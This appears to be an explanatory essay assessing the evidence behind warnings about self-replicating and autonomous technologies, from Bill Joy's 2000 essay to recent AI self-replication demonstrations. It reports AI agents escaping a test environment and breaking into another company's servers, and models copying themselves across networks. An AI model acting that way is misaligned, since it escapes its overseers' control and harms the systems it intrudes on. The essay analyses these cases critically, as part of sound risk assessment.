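# Evidence for warnings about self-replicating and autonomous technologies

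## What the warnings claim and what could count as evidence

Since the 1980s, scientists and engineers have warned that machines, microbes or programs able to copy themselves, or to act without a person's approval, could escape control and cause a catastrophe. The American engineer Eric Drexler gave the worry its best-known form in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described tiny machines turning living matter into more of themselves, a scenario known as gray goo. The computer scientist Bill Joy broadened the worry in a 2000 essay, and later warnings concern laboratory-made bacteria, computer worms, autonomous weapons and AI models that copy themselves from one computer to the next. The fear itself is older. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, cites writers who voiced it in every decade from the 1910s to the 2000s. The lack of a disaster over that period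 is little evidence either way, because for most of it nobody could build the machines in question.

Most warnings mix measurable claims with images that nobody could measure. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, does this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The time frame and the damage are measurable, but the takeover isn't until somebody defines it. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that the more useful question is what "take over" means operationally.

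A checkable claim states what people would observe if it were true or false, and by when or under what conditions. Some sceptics think the gravest warnings contain no such claims. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out the premises of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's case: claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the story of AI destroying humanity contradicts itself, since it needs a system able to wreck the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it. The last premise is weak, because a very capable system can still pursue a badly specified goal. The demand for tests is fair, but it has to be applied to each claim separately and can't discredit the whole subject. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports a claim from Anthropic that if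 small AI models keep improving at their historical rate, they will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. This claim is checkable because it gives a date and a condition, and anyone with the models can run the test.

### Replicators and autonomous systems

A replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself, whether a microbe, a machine or a program. A copied file that no computer runs is not a working copy, because it will never copy anything further. The mathematician John von Neumann treated self-reproduction as a problem of logic in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a paper he read in September 1948. After von Neumann's death, Arthur Burks completed his fuller account, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). According to the university notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann was looking for the threshold of complexity beyond which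 a machine can reproduce without outside control.

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, regardless of who set its goal. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. In Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), the computer scientist Vishal Misra objects to calling the agents rogue, because they did what their training had rewarded. He may well be right, but the agents were still autonomous because nobody approved the break-in.

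Replication and autonomy are separate properties. Bacteria replicate without making decisions, and an autonomous weapon can pick targets without copying itself. Replication can make a small accident large. A burst tank spills only what it held, but the harm from an escaped replicator depends on what happens after the escape far more than on the amount released. If the population doubles at a steady rate, releasing a thousand copies instead of one puts it only about ten doublings ahead.

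### The arithmetic of growth

For a population that doubles at a steady pace,

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number of replicators at the start, t the time elapsed and T the doubling time. Thirty doublings turn one copy into about a billion. With a doubling time of a day that takes a month, and with a doubling time of a year it takes thirty years, which leaves people a good while to respond. So a frightening sentence may have a number hidden in it. Drexler wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", in a passage that *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* reproduces. The dust is an image, but "days" puts a ceiling on T, and a physicist can ask whether any machine could meet it.

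The formula holds only while T stays constant, and T depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of working copies each replicator makes before it stops. Each generation multiplies the population by R, so after n generations it stands at N₀ × Rⁿ. After 50 generations, a population with R = 1.1 has grown about 117 times, while one with R = 0.9 has shrunk to about half a percent of its original size. The difference of 0.2 between these values of R is far too small to show in any description of the replicator.

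Everything therefore turns on what keeps R above 1. Epidemiologists have a simple expression for this, which *Structure of epidemic models* derives for infectious disease and which carries over to other replicators:

R = β × s / γ

Here β is the rate at which one copy would make new ones if every target were open to it, s is the share of targets still open, and γ is the rate at which copies stop working. A shortage of materials or energy lowers β. Replication itself lowers s by using up targets. If R starts at 3, growth ends once two thirds of them are gone. Countermeasures such as antibiotics or software patches raise γ or lower s. Real outbreaks, including those of computer worms, have run into all of these limits.

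R is difficult to measure because observers seldom see the first case of an outbreak, and *The Failure of R0* points out that different methods of calculating it often give different results. Chance also matters while numbers are small. *Inference for epidemic models with time‐varying infection rates*, a study of a moth that infests British oaks, notes that an outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1. In the simplest model, a line founded by a single copy dies out with probability 1/R, which is about 91% for R = 1.1. One harmless escape is therefore poor evidence of safety. After twenty independent escapes of the same replicator, the chance that at least one has taken hold is about 85%.

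The more useful criticisms of Amodei's warning are about R, though the critics do not use the term. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. Companies that sell access to models can cut an attacker off, and an attacker who uses freely downloadable models still has to pay for the computing. Lee called this a leash that defenders never had on a botnet. If he is right, β is low and stays low until replicators can steal computing power faster than they use it.

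### Five kinds of support

Trend evidence extends past measurements forward. Anthropic's end-of-2026 date is an example. A trend can show that an ability will arrive without any new invention, if the cause of past improvement continues, and it gives a date that people can check against the outcome. It cannot show that this cause will last or that the quantity measured is the one that matters. A model's score on a replication test may rise for years while R on the real internet stays below 1.

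A mechanism argument is an inference from physics, biology or engineering about what could happen. It is strongest when it rules something out. When it shows that something is possible, it doesn't establish how likely that is or when it would happen. For example, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler still held that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, but he now argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. This removed much of the reason to expect anyone to build them.

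People tend to find a demonstration more convincing than either, with some reason. In a demonstration, researchers show the feared ability, or part of it, under stated conditions. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes one from May 2026, in which the safety group Palisade Research told AI models to break into other computers on a closed network and copy themselves there. Some succeeded, which shows that some models can do it. But the researchers had planted the security holes, and the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Because the models were following instructions, the test measured capability (what a system can do when told to) but not propensity (what it tends to do without being told).

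In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies by asking whether each test measures the ability it names, whether it covers the whole of that ability, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the third question. The researchers rated the evidence that AI models can replicate autonomously as "speculative" because the two relevant studies conflicted. Those studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so the rating is already old. Uuk and colleagues also stress that weak evidence does not disprove the risk, because a responsible researcher cannot release a dangerous replicator to see how far it gets, and so the best possible test may never take place.

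A comparison case is an earlier technology or event used to judge a new one, and it is useful only to the extent that the two share the same causes. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* sets Anthropic's warning beside Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices. Kimwolf is good evidence that huge numbers of devices are badly secured and that one operator can seize them, but it is poor evidence about the spread of AI models, because ordinary malicious software is much smaller than an AI model. O'Reilly estimated that an AI replicator might have to push 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each machine it took, which a defender would probably notice.

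The last kind of evidence is the expert estimate, a probability or date that someone gives by judgement. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%. Where no measurements exist, such an estimate may be the best guide available, and it at least shows how worried an informed person is. But no single outcome short of extinction can show whether an estimate like this one is right or wrong, so its value depends on the expert's reasons and past record. If the expert based the estimate on a trend, citing both the estimate and the trend would count the same evidence twice.

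### Fear as a substitute for reasons

An emotional appeal is wording, an image or a story that raises fear without adding a reason to believe the claim. Some frightening wording is also informative. Anthropic's researchers wrote that AI replicators might become a "digital slime mold", which is unpleasant to picture but also describes how they might grow, slowly and spread thinly over insecure machines. A reference to the *Terminator* films gives no such detail.

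People can fear that AI is behind a failure without much evidence. When computer failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and the bank JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's belief that a superintelligence could be responsible, though he said he was 98% certain that these were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a router installation at the regulator and a software bug at the bank.

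A frightening tone does not make a claim false. News that a replicator's R had risen from 0.9 to 1.1 could sound dull, but it would mean that the replicator had gone from dying out to spreading. Calm claims can also be wrong. Sceptics had argued that AI models were too large to move around and could not find enough computing power on their own. Anthropic's researchers then got 15 cheap Android TV boxes to run a fairly large model together, though slowly. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that running a small model on cheap TVs was no security crisis and detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". His first point is a fair one about how much the demonstration shows. His second is about motive, as is the argument in *Humanity in the Age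 of AI* (2025) that talk of extinction works as ideology and draws attention away from surveillance and concentrated power. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but it does not show whether the claim is true.

### From "it can be built" to "it cannot be stopped"

A typical scenario has five steps: someone can build the technology, someone will build it, it escapes, it spreads, and nobody can stop it. Each step needs its own evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) adopt the rule that support for one step does not automatically carry over to the whole pathway. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel made a similar point more bluntly, telling Sabin that you can invent endless science-fiction plots if you "don't have to show your predicates".

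Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then about 33%. If a laboratory proved that someone can build the replicator, the first step would rise to 100% and the total to 41%. But if the other four steps had only a 10% chance each, the same proof would raise the total from 0.008% to 0.01%. Even a spectacular demonstration may therefore raise the total substantially or hardly at all, depending on how likely the other steps are.

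The multiplication can also understate the risk. It covers only one route, and Sienicki and Sienicki caution that blocking one pathway leaves others open. A single weakness, such as careless security, may also make several steps more likely at once. Even a replicator that nobody can stop need not end civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, since people live in many places and some could adapt.

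To assess a warning, readers need to know what it claims, by when, what would refute it, and what people have found so far. Amodei's warning has a time frame of 6 to 12 months from September 2026, which means March to September 2027. But it says that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, so it could still be true if no takeover had happened by October 2027, because the swarm might have had the ability and never used it. To make the warning checkable, somebody would have to specify what share of the internet's machines the swarm must hold, for how long, and in what test. OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into one company during a hacking test with their safety filters switched off. In Anthropic's October experiments, GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and stronger models completed every step of copying themselves on a simplified network, while smaller models completed only some.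 Neither result gives a value for R on the open internet.

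## Bill Joy's 2000 essay and its dated predictions

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine in April 2000, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could lead to human extinction. Bill Joy was then the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had cofounded. People listened partly because he had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and contributed to the Java programming language. His essay is easier to check than most warnings of its kind because he gave dates for several of its claims, the latest being 2030.

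### From replication to relinquishment

Joy argued that, unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered microbe, a molecular machine or a robot might copy itself and soon be beyond control. Genetic engineers already worked with organisms that copy themselves, while nanotechnologists and roboticists had little more than designs for machines that could. To suggest that replication might be more common than people assumed, Joy cited a 1996 article by the biologist Stuart Kauffman about a short protein fragment that speeds up its own production. This is one of the few laboratory findings in the essay, and it involves a molecule very different from a robot.

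Joy expected that a small group or even one person could do the damage with knowledge alone, because the new technologies would need neither big facilities nor rare materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and the biological and chemical weapons programmes of the 20th century tended to be large. Joy also expected nobody to hold back, because companies were competing to develop all three technologies for profit, through a series of small steps that each looked sensible.

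Drexler had proposed a defense made of nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that nothing could prevent such a system from attacking the biosphere itself. He thought that shields against engineered germs and robots would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat, and that moving into space would abandon most people. The only option he saw was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international ban of 1972. He wanted inspections and a code of ethics for scientists to support relinquishment.

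The premise about shields has the least support, although the conclusion depends on it. Joy compared such shields to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A missile shield has to be nearly perfect because a few warheads can destroy several cities, whereas a defence against a replicator can miss many copies as long as it keeps R, the average number of new copies each one produces, below 1. That may still be too difficult against a fast or well-hidden replicator, but Joy gave no estimate of how fast the replicator would spread or the defence would respond.

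### The forecasts for 2010 and 2020

The essay gives dates for four predictions. Joy expected molecular electronics, in which single molecules do the work of transistors, to mature and become enormously lucrative "within this decade", or by about 2010. He thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely" within 20 years. He also thought machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 would probably exist by 2030, and that an intelligent robot seemed possible by then. Once such a robot existed, he wrote, it would be "only a small step" to a species of robots that make improved copies of themselves.

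The forecast about molecular electronics failed, since nobody was selling computers built from single-molecule circuits in 2010 and nobody is today. The assembler forecast failed as well. Pethokoukis writes in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that the nanotechnology people got is mostly a branch of materials science, which puts tiny particles in waterproof fabrics, scratch-resistant coatings and engine lubricants. A defender could reply that Joy predicted only an "enabling breakthrough", which may have happened unrecognised, but nobody can check that claim.

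The two failures had a common origin. Around 1990, conversations with physicists persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics was now practical. The computing forecast depended on the same news, because until then Joy had expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to reach physical limits around 2010. The robot forecast depended on the computing forecast. The four apparent pieces of trend evidence therefore rest largely on one expert's opinion.

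How harshly to judge Joy depends partly on whether his two failed forecasts were independent. Suppose he would have given each a 70% chance of coming true. If they were independent, the chance of both failing was only 9%, which would suggest serious overconfidence. If they could only come true or fail together, the chance was 30%, and he may simply have been unlucky in his choice of informant.

Pethokoukis, though he doesn't admire the essay, also suggests an excuse for its failed nanotechnology forecast. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000, never pursued Drexler's machines, possibly because of fears that Joy had helped to spread. If so, Joy's warning helped to prevent what he predicted. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why his forecast for molecular electronics also failed, since that technology promised profits and frightened hardly anyone.

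Wired looked back at the essay in 2008 and reported that none of the three technologies had reached the level Joy's scenario required. That was correct, but none of his deadlines had passed yet.

### A million times as powerful

A million is about 2²⁰, so a million-fold increase takes about 20 doublings. Over the 30 years from 2000 to 2030, that is one doubling every 18 months.

A fast personal computer in spring 2000 had a 1-gigahertz Intel Pentium III processor, which could do at most about 4 billion calculations a second on 32-bit numbers. A fair modern counterpart is the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that Nvidia began selling in January 2025 for about $2,000. How much faster the card is depends heavily on the measure used.

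| Measure | 2000 | 2025 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of the fastest desktop processors | 1 gigahertz | about 6 gigahertz | 6 times | 2.6 |
| Peak 32-bit calculations per second (Pentium III, RTX 5090) | 4 billion | 105 trillion | 26,000 times | 14.7 |
| Peak calculations per second at the lowest precision that each chip's figure uses (32-bit, then 4-bit) | 4 billion | 3,350 trillion | 840,000 times | 19.7 |

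Joy's schedule requires 16.7 doublings in 25 years, or roughly a 100,000-fold increase. The card is two doublings behind in 32-bit arithmetic. At that pace, about one doubling every 20 months, a home computer in 2030 would be about 200,000 times as powerful as one from 2000. In 4-bit arithmetic, which is good enough for running many AI models, the card had almost reached Joy's million-fold increase five years early. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Nvidia's figure also counts calculations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. All the calculation figures are peak rates, which a graphics chip approaches only when the work splits into thousands of parts that can run at the same time. A program that has to run step by step gains far less.

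The answer also depends on what counts as a machine. Joy wrote of machines that people could build "in quantity" and did not mention a price. About 40 of these cards working together pass the millionfold mark on 32-bit arithmetic, and large data centres hold many thousands of comparable chips. If such a group of cards counts as one machine, the forecast has already come true. If he meant something an ordinary person could buy, it will probably come true a few years late, but it is still the best of his dated forecasts.

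But his reason for the prediction was wrong. Chipmakers still make transistors by printing patterns on silicon with light, and most of the gain came from putting more transistors on a chip and running them in parallel. Joy soon revised his view, telling Reiss (2003) in the interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* that conventional silicon would keep improving for at least another decade and that Moore's law might end around 2014.

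### The intelligent robot and the "small step"

Joy's forecast about robots does not come due for another four years. He based it on computing power, but a fast computer without the right program is no more intelligent than a slow one. He also assumed that thinking is a kind of computation. In the 2000s it was reasonable to doubt this, because half a century of effort had not produced a program that could converse as well as a bright toddler. That reason no longer holds, since language models now converse fluently and outscore specialists on several written tests of biology.

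None of this settles whether a machine could be conscious. In the hotel-bar conversation that first alarmed Joy, the philosopher John Searle argued that robots couldn't become conscious, so people would not merge with them or turn into them. His objection matters to Kurzweil's hope of living on as a machine, but much less to Joy's fear, because a robot could have the skill to displace people without feeling anything.

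Joy's "small step" to a robot species is much harder to defend. A robot contains motors, batteries and computer chips, and making a modern chip takes a huge factory, extremely pure materials and suppliers in many countries. No robot can produce all its own parts from raw materials. As long as people own the factories, they decide how many robots to make and can choose to make none. This dependence on factories is a more serious problem than a missed date, because it contradicts Joy's premise that the new technologies would need no large facilities. That premise is plausible for microbes and was at least part of the plan for assemblers, but it is plainly untrue of robots.

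Replication is a much smaller step for a program, which needs only an existing computer, and some of the AI models in Anthropic's October experiments replicated themselves on a simplified network. Joy, who knew networks well, regarded replication on them as a nuisance that could at worst take a network down.

### Whether knowledge is enough

Joy gave no date for his claim about knowledge-enabled mass destruction, but researchers can test part of it. If knowledge were the only barrier, an expert adviser should make beginners much better at laboratory biology, and AI models make it possible to test this.

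*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone through tasks that together simulate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

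AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but with only nine successes in all, the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. The group with AI did better in four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin, and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

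The trial counts against Joy's claim in its literal form, since about 94% of the participants failed even though the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials. It gives his concern about rare individuals some support, because nine beginners did finish, each in at most 156 hours and without a human teacher. But finishing the tasks is far from causing mass destruction, and the organisers had provided the facilities that Joy said nobody would need.

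One explanation for why the AI helped so little is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire with their hands and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the explanation. They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the tasks. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had made the right choices on paper and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

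The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% is an upper limit, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the trial's main result describes models from mid-2025, and it would be rash to assume that it still holds.

AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the beginners were not using them as well as they could have. Professional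 scientists seem to see a similar difference between computer and laboratory work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Joy was therefore right that knowledge would become much easier to get, but wrong that knowledge alone is enough, at least for beginners in 2025. The important question now is how much of the remaining difficulty comes from hands-on work, and the reanalysis suggests that it is less than the trial first seemed to show.

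### The passages that work on the reader's feelings

Much of the essay's force comes from how Joy presents a long passage he quotes early on, about people becoming so dependent on machines that they could no longer switch them off. He reveals only afterwards that the author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy had the same surprise when he first read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he used to hand the book to friends and watch their reactions. The passage argues that machines make better decisions, so people hand over more of them, until the system is too complex for anyone to take back control. Kaczynski's crimes don't make this argument stronger or weaker, but the surprise unsettles readers and perhaps makes them feel that an idea shared by a murderer and a leading roboticist must have some truth in it.

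Quoting Kaczynski was also a tactical mistake. The Register (2000) noted within weeks that sensationalists had seized on the quotation, although Joy's real subject was self-replication. Three years later Joy told Reiss that he wished people reading the essay on the web could tell more easily when he was quoting someone else.

*The White Plague*, a novel by Frank Herbert, plays a similar part. In it, a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague. Joy uses the title as his name for what genetic engineering might let somebody do. The novel illustrates why someone might release such a disease, but it provides no evidence about whether one person could make it. The Borg, the half-mechanical conquerors in *Star Trek*, add even less to his argument. Joy asks why such stories had not worried him earlier, and one good answer is that they were fiction.

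Joy's anecdote about his grandmother has real evidence behind it. She was a nurse who disapproved of the overuse of antibiotics, and bacteria did become resistant. Joy concludes from this that the commonsense view is "often right, in advance of the scientific evidence", but he doesn't count the times when common sense was wrong, which he would need to do to know how often it is right. His rule would also make any warning impossible to check, since a lack of evidence could always mean that the evidence had yet to arrive.

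Joy also recounts that before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the danger at three in a million, and Edward Teller, whose earlier calculation had caused the alarm, says he was later able to rule it out. Joy uses the story to show that scientists press on despite danger, but it also shows them taking a frightening possibility seriously and settling the question with physics. For the extinction risk he warns about, Joy cites only estimates from experts, such as the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30%.

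### What the critics got right and wrong

John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision. They wrote that forecasters like him count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial, and forget that governments, courts, markets and protesters change what becomes of a technology. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they collected forecasts that had gone wrong. In 1940 a physicist promised household nuclear plants and cars powered by a typewriter-sized reactor. As late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100.

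The remark about counting applies exactly to Joy's "small step" to a robot species. The list of failed forecasts is weaker evidence, because Brown and Duguid picked the failures. They also concede that hardly anyone predicts explosive growth when it does happen, as it did with the web after the Mosaic browser appeared. If forecasters are that bad, the future could just as easily turn out more dangerous than Joy expected as less dangerous.

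Their main example of society slowing a technology is genetically modified food. Within a couple of years, protests, boycotts and lawsuits had turned an apparently unstoppable industry into a struggling one. One company had earned less than $1 million by licensing a modified maize and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the resulting contamination. This is good evidence that the public can slow down a product that needs customers, but it is little evidence that the public could prevent an accident or stop someone who wants to spread a disease, since that person doesn't depend on customers.

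Brown and Duguid make a stronger argument when they say that replication depends on an environment. They quote the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, who wrote that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled conditions and lack the adaptability that living things have evolved. This is a serious obstacle for machines, but an engineered microbe starts out with that adaptability, and their own example of an aquarium seaweed on the Mediterranean floor shows how widely an organism can spread once it finds a suitable place. They add that a virus that is too efficient kills its host and therefore itself. This is only partly reassuring, because a virus can keep killing hosts as long as it reaches new ones first.

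Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning ability and common sense of a five-year-old. They also predicted that machines would lack simple common sense for a long time. Two decades may count as a long time, but a reader who relied on them in 2001 would have been less prepared for the AI of the 2020s than one who relied on Joy. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. That rating can't yet be confirmed, because "eventually" has no end date.

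Other critics accepted much of the danger but objected to Joy's remedy, relinquishment. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called it unworkable. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and military power, and that if only responsible people did so, the knowledge would stay with the rest. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect.

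That comparison is less one-sided than More makes it. Nuclear weapons spread to only a handful of countries, which is a partial success. But this gives Joy limited support, because inspectors can track uranium and he believed that his three technologies would leave no such trail. The ban on biological weapons, his favourite precedent, was also hard to verify. The Soviet Union joined it and then kept running a large secret programme to develop them. A similar ban on replicators might fail if even one party cheated.

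More objects on moral grounds that giving up these technologies would condemn billions of people to diseases the technologies could cure. The strength of this objection depends on how much Joy wanted to give up, and Joy was vague about that. More also says that mere survival is ethically inadequate, so relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances. Evidence could not settle this ethical question. More's factual judgements have aged badly. He dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, yet of the three kinds of replicator Joy warned about, living things are still the only ones anyone can make.

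Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, comes closest to Joy's view. He had introduced Joy to these dangers and often defended their feasibility against sceptics, who he thought underestimated exponential progress. He put nanotechnological replicators at least one decade away and probably more than two. This forecast was more cautious than Joy's and has held up better. But he thought banning whole fields would deny people treatments and drive the work underground. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers give up only particular designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. One proposal, Merkle's "broadcast architecture", would make each machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so the owner could stop replication by switching off the server.

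This remedy is better than Joy's because it specifies what people must not build. But a developer who wants a dangerous replicator will leave the server out, and Kurzweil admits that the method is impossible in ordinary biology, where every cell carries its own instructions. The safeguard would therefore work best on self-replicating machines, which still don't exist.

### The case for Joy

*Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, a hostile article, concedes that Joy's views have since become completely mainstream and names Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among those who now give similar warnings. His predictions are a better defence of him than the popularity of his views. In 2000 he told the computer industry that its products might lead, within about 30 years, to machines that could replace people, and that the hardware would be ready. Critics who knew the field well thought this was far off, but the hardware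 has nearly arrived and machine intelligence has come much further than they expected. Pethokoukis, who denies that the essay was prescient, wrote that AI had recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate about whether the future needs people, at least as workers.

Joy also expected companies to develop the dangerous technologies, for commercial reasons and under competitive pressure, and he thought this would make restraint harder than it had been with nuclear weapons. That accurately describes AI in 2026, and Amodei, who issued his own warning, heads one of those companies. Because the prediction is about incentives, it doesn't depend on molecular electronics or anything else Hasslacher told Joy.

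Even a sympathetic reader has trouble with the essay's remedy. In 2003 Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written, and that the essay would have been less striking if he had proposed solutions. He had since written two book manuscripts. The first was a warning that he thought people no longer needed. The second set out what to do, but he was holding it back because he was not satisfied with his prescriptions.

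## The record of technology forecasts and extinction estimates

Joy supported his warning by extrapolating the growth of computing power and by citing experts' estimates of the risk of extinction. Most later warnings use at least one of these kinds of evidence. Extrapolated trends have been fairly accurate over short periods, and statisticians can estimate how quickly their accuracy declines over longer ones. Individual forecasters have been less accurate, and their forecasts are much harder to score. Estimates of extinction risk have no track record, so any case for trusting them has to rest on something other than past accuracy.

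### How far a trend can carry a forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. In a random walk, each step starts from wherever the last one ended, and the drift is the average step. In symbols,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% in a typical year. A technology that has a bad year does not tend to catch up afterwards, because the next step starts from the new, higher cost.

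A forecaster who uses this model works out μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error of the forecast, measured in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift, and its effect grows with the forecast horizon and shrinks with more data. The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate, and it matters only when m is small.

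A forecaster might, for example, have 20 years of data on a technology whose cost has fallen by 10% a year with a K of 0.15, which are Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar panels.

| | 5 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of later shocks (τ) | 5 | 30 |
| Contribution of the misjudged drift (τ²/m) | 1.25 | 45 |
| Forecast cost, as a share of today's | 61% | 5% |
| Range within one typical error | 41% to 90% | 1.3% to 20% |
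| Typical error, expressed as years of progress | 4 | 14 |

The 5-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the 30-year forecast by a factor of 4. The last row matters most for warnings, because they tend to name a year. Advances in computer hardware are easier to date because hardware improves very quickly compared with the size of its shocks. With Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors, the typical error on a 30-year forecast is only about four years, so it is not unusual that Joy's computing forecast came true a few years late.

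Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates for 53 technologies and comparing them with the actual costs. Each forecast used only five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Allowing for this raises the factors in the example from 1.5 and 4 to about 1.7 and 6.5. At the longest horizons, progress was also slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

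This is a good result for such a simple method, but the test slightly overstates the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out. Experts also did badly on nuclear power, and for several decades their forecasts of American costs were too low by about a factor of three.

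Knowing more about the cause of a trend does not seem to improve forecasts much. Many economists expect costs to fall with experience, measured by the total number of units manufacturers have made, and not simply with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) reports that forecasts based on total production were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time, and that the two methods usually missed in the same direction.

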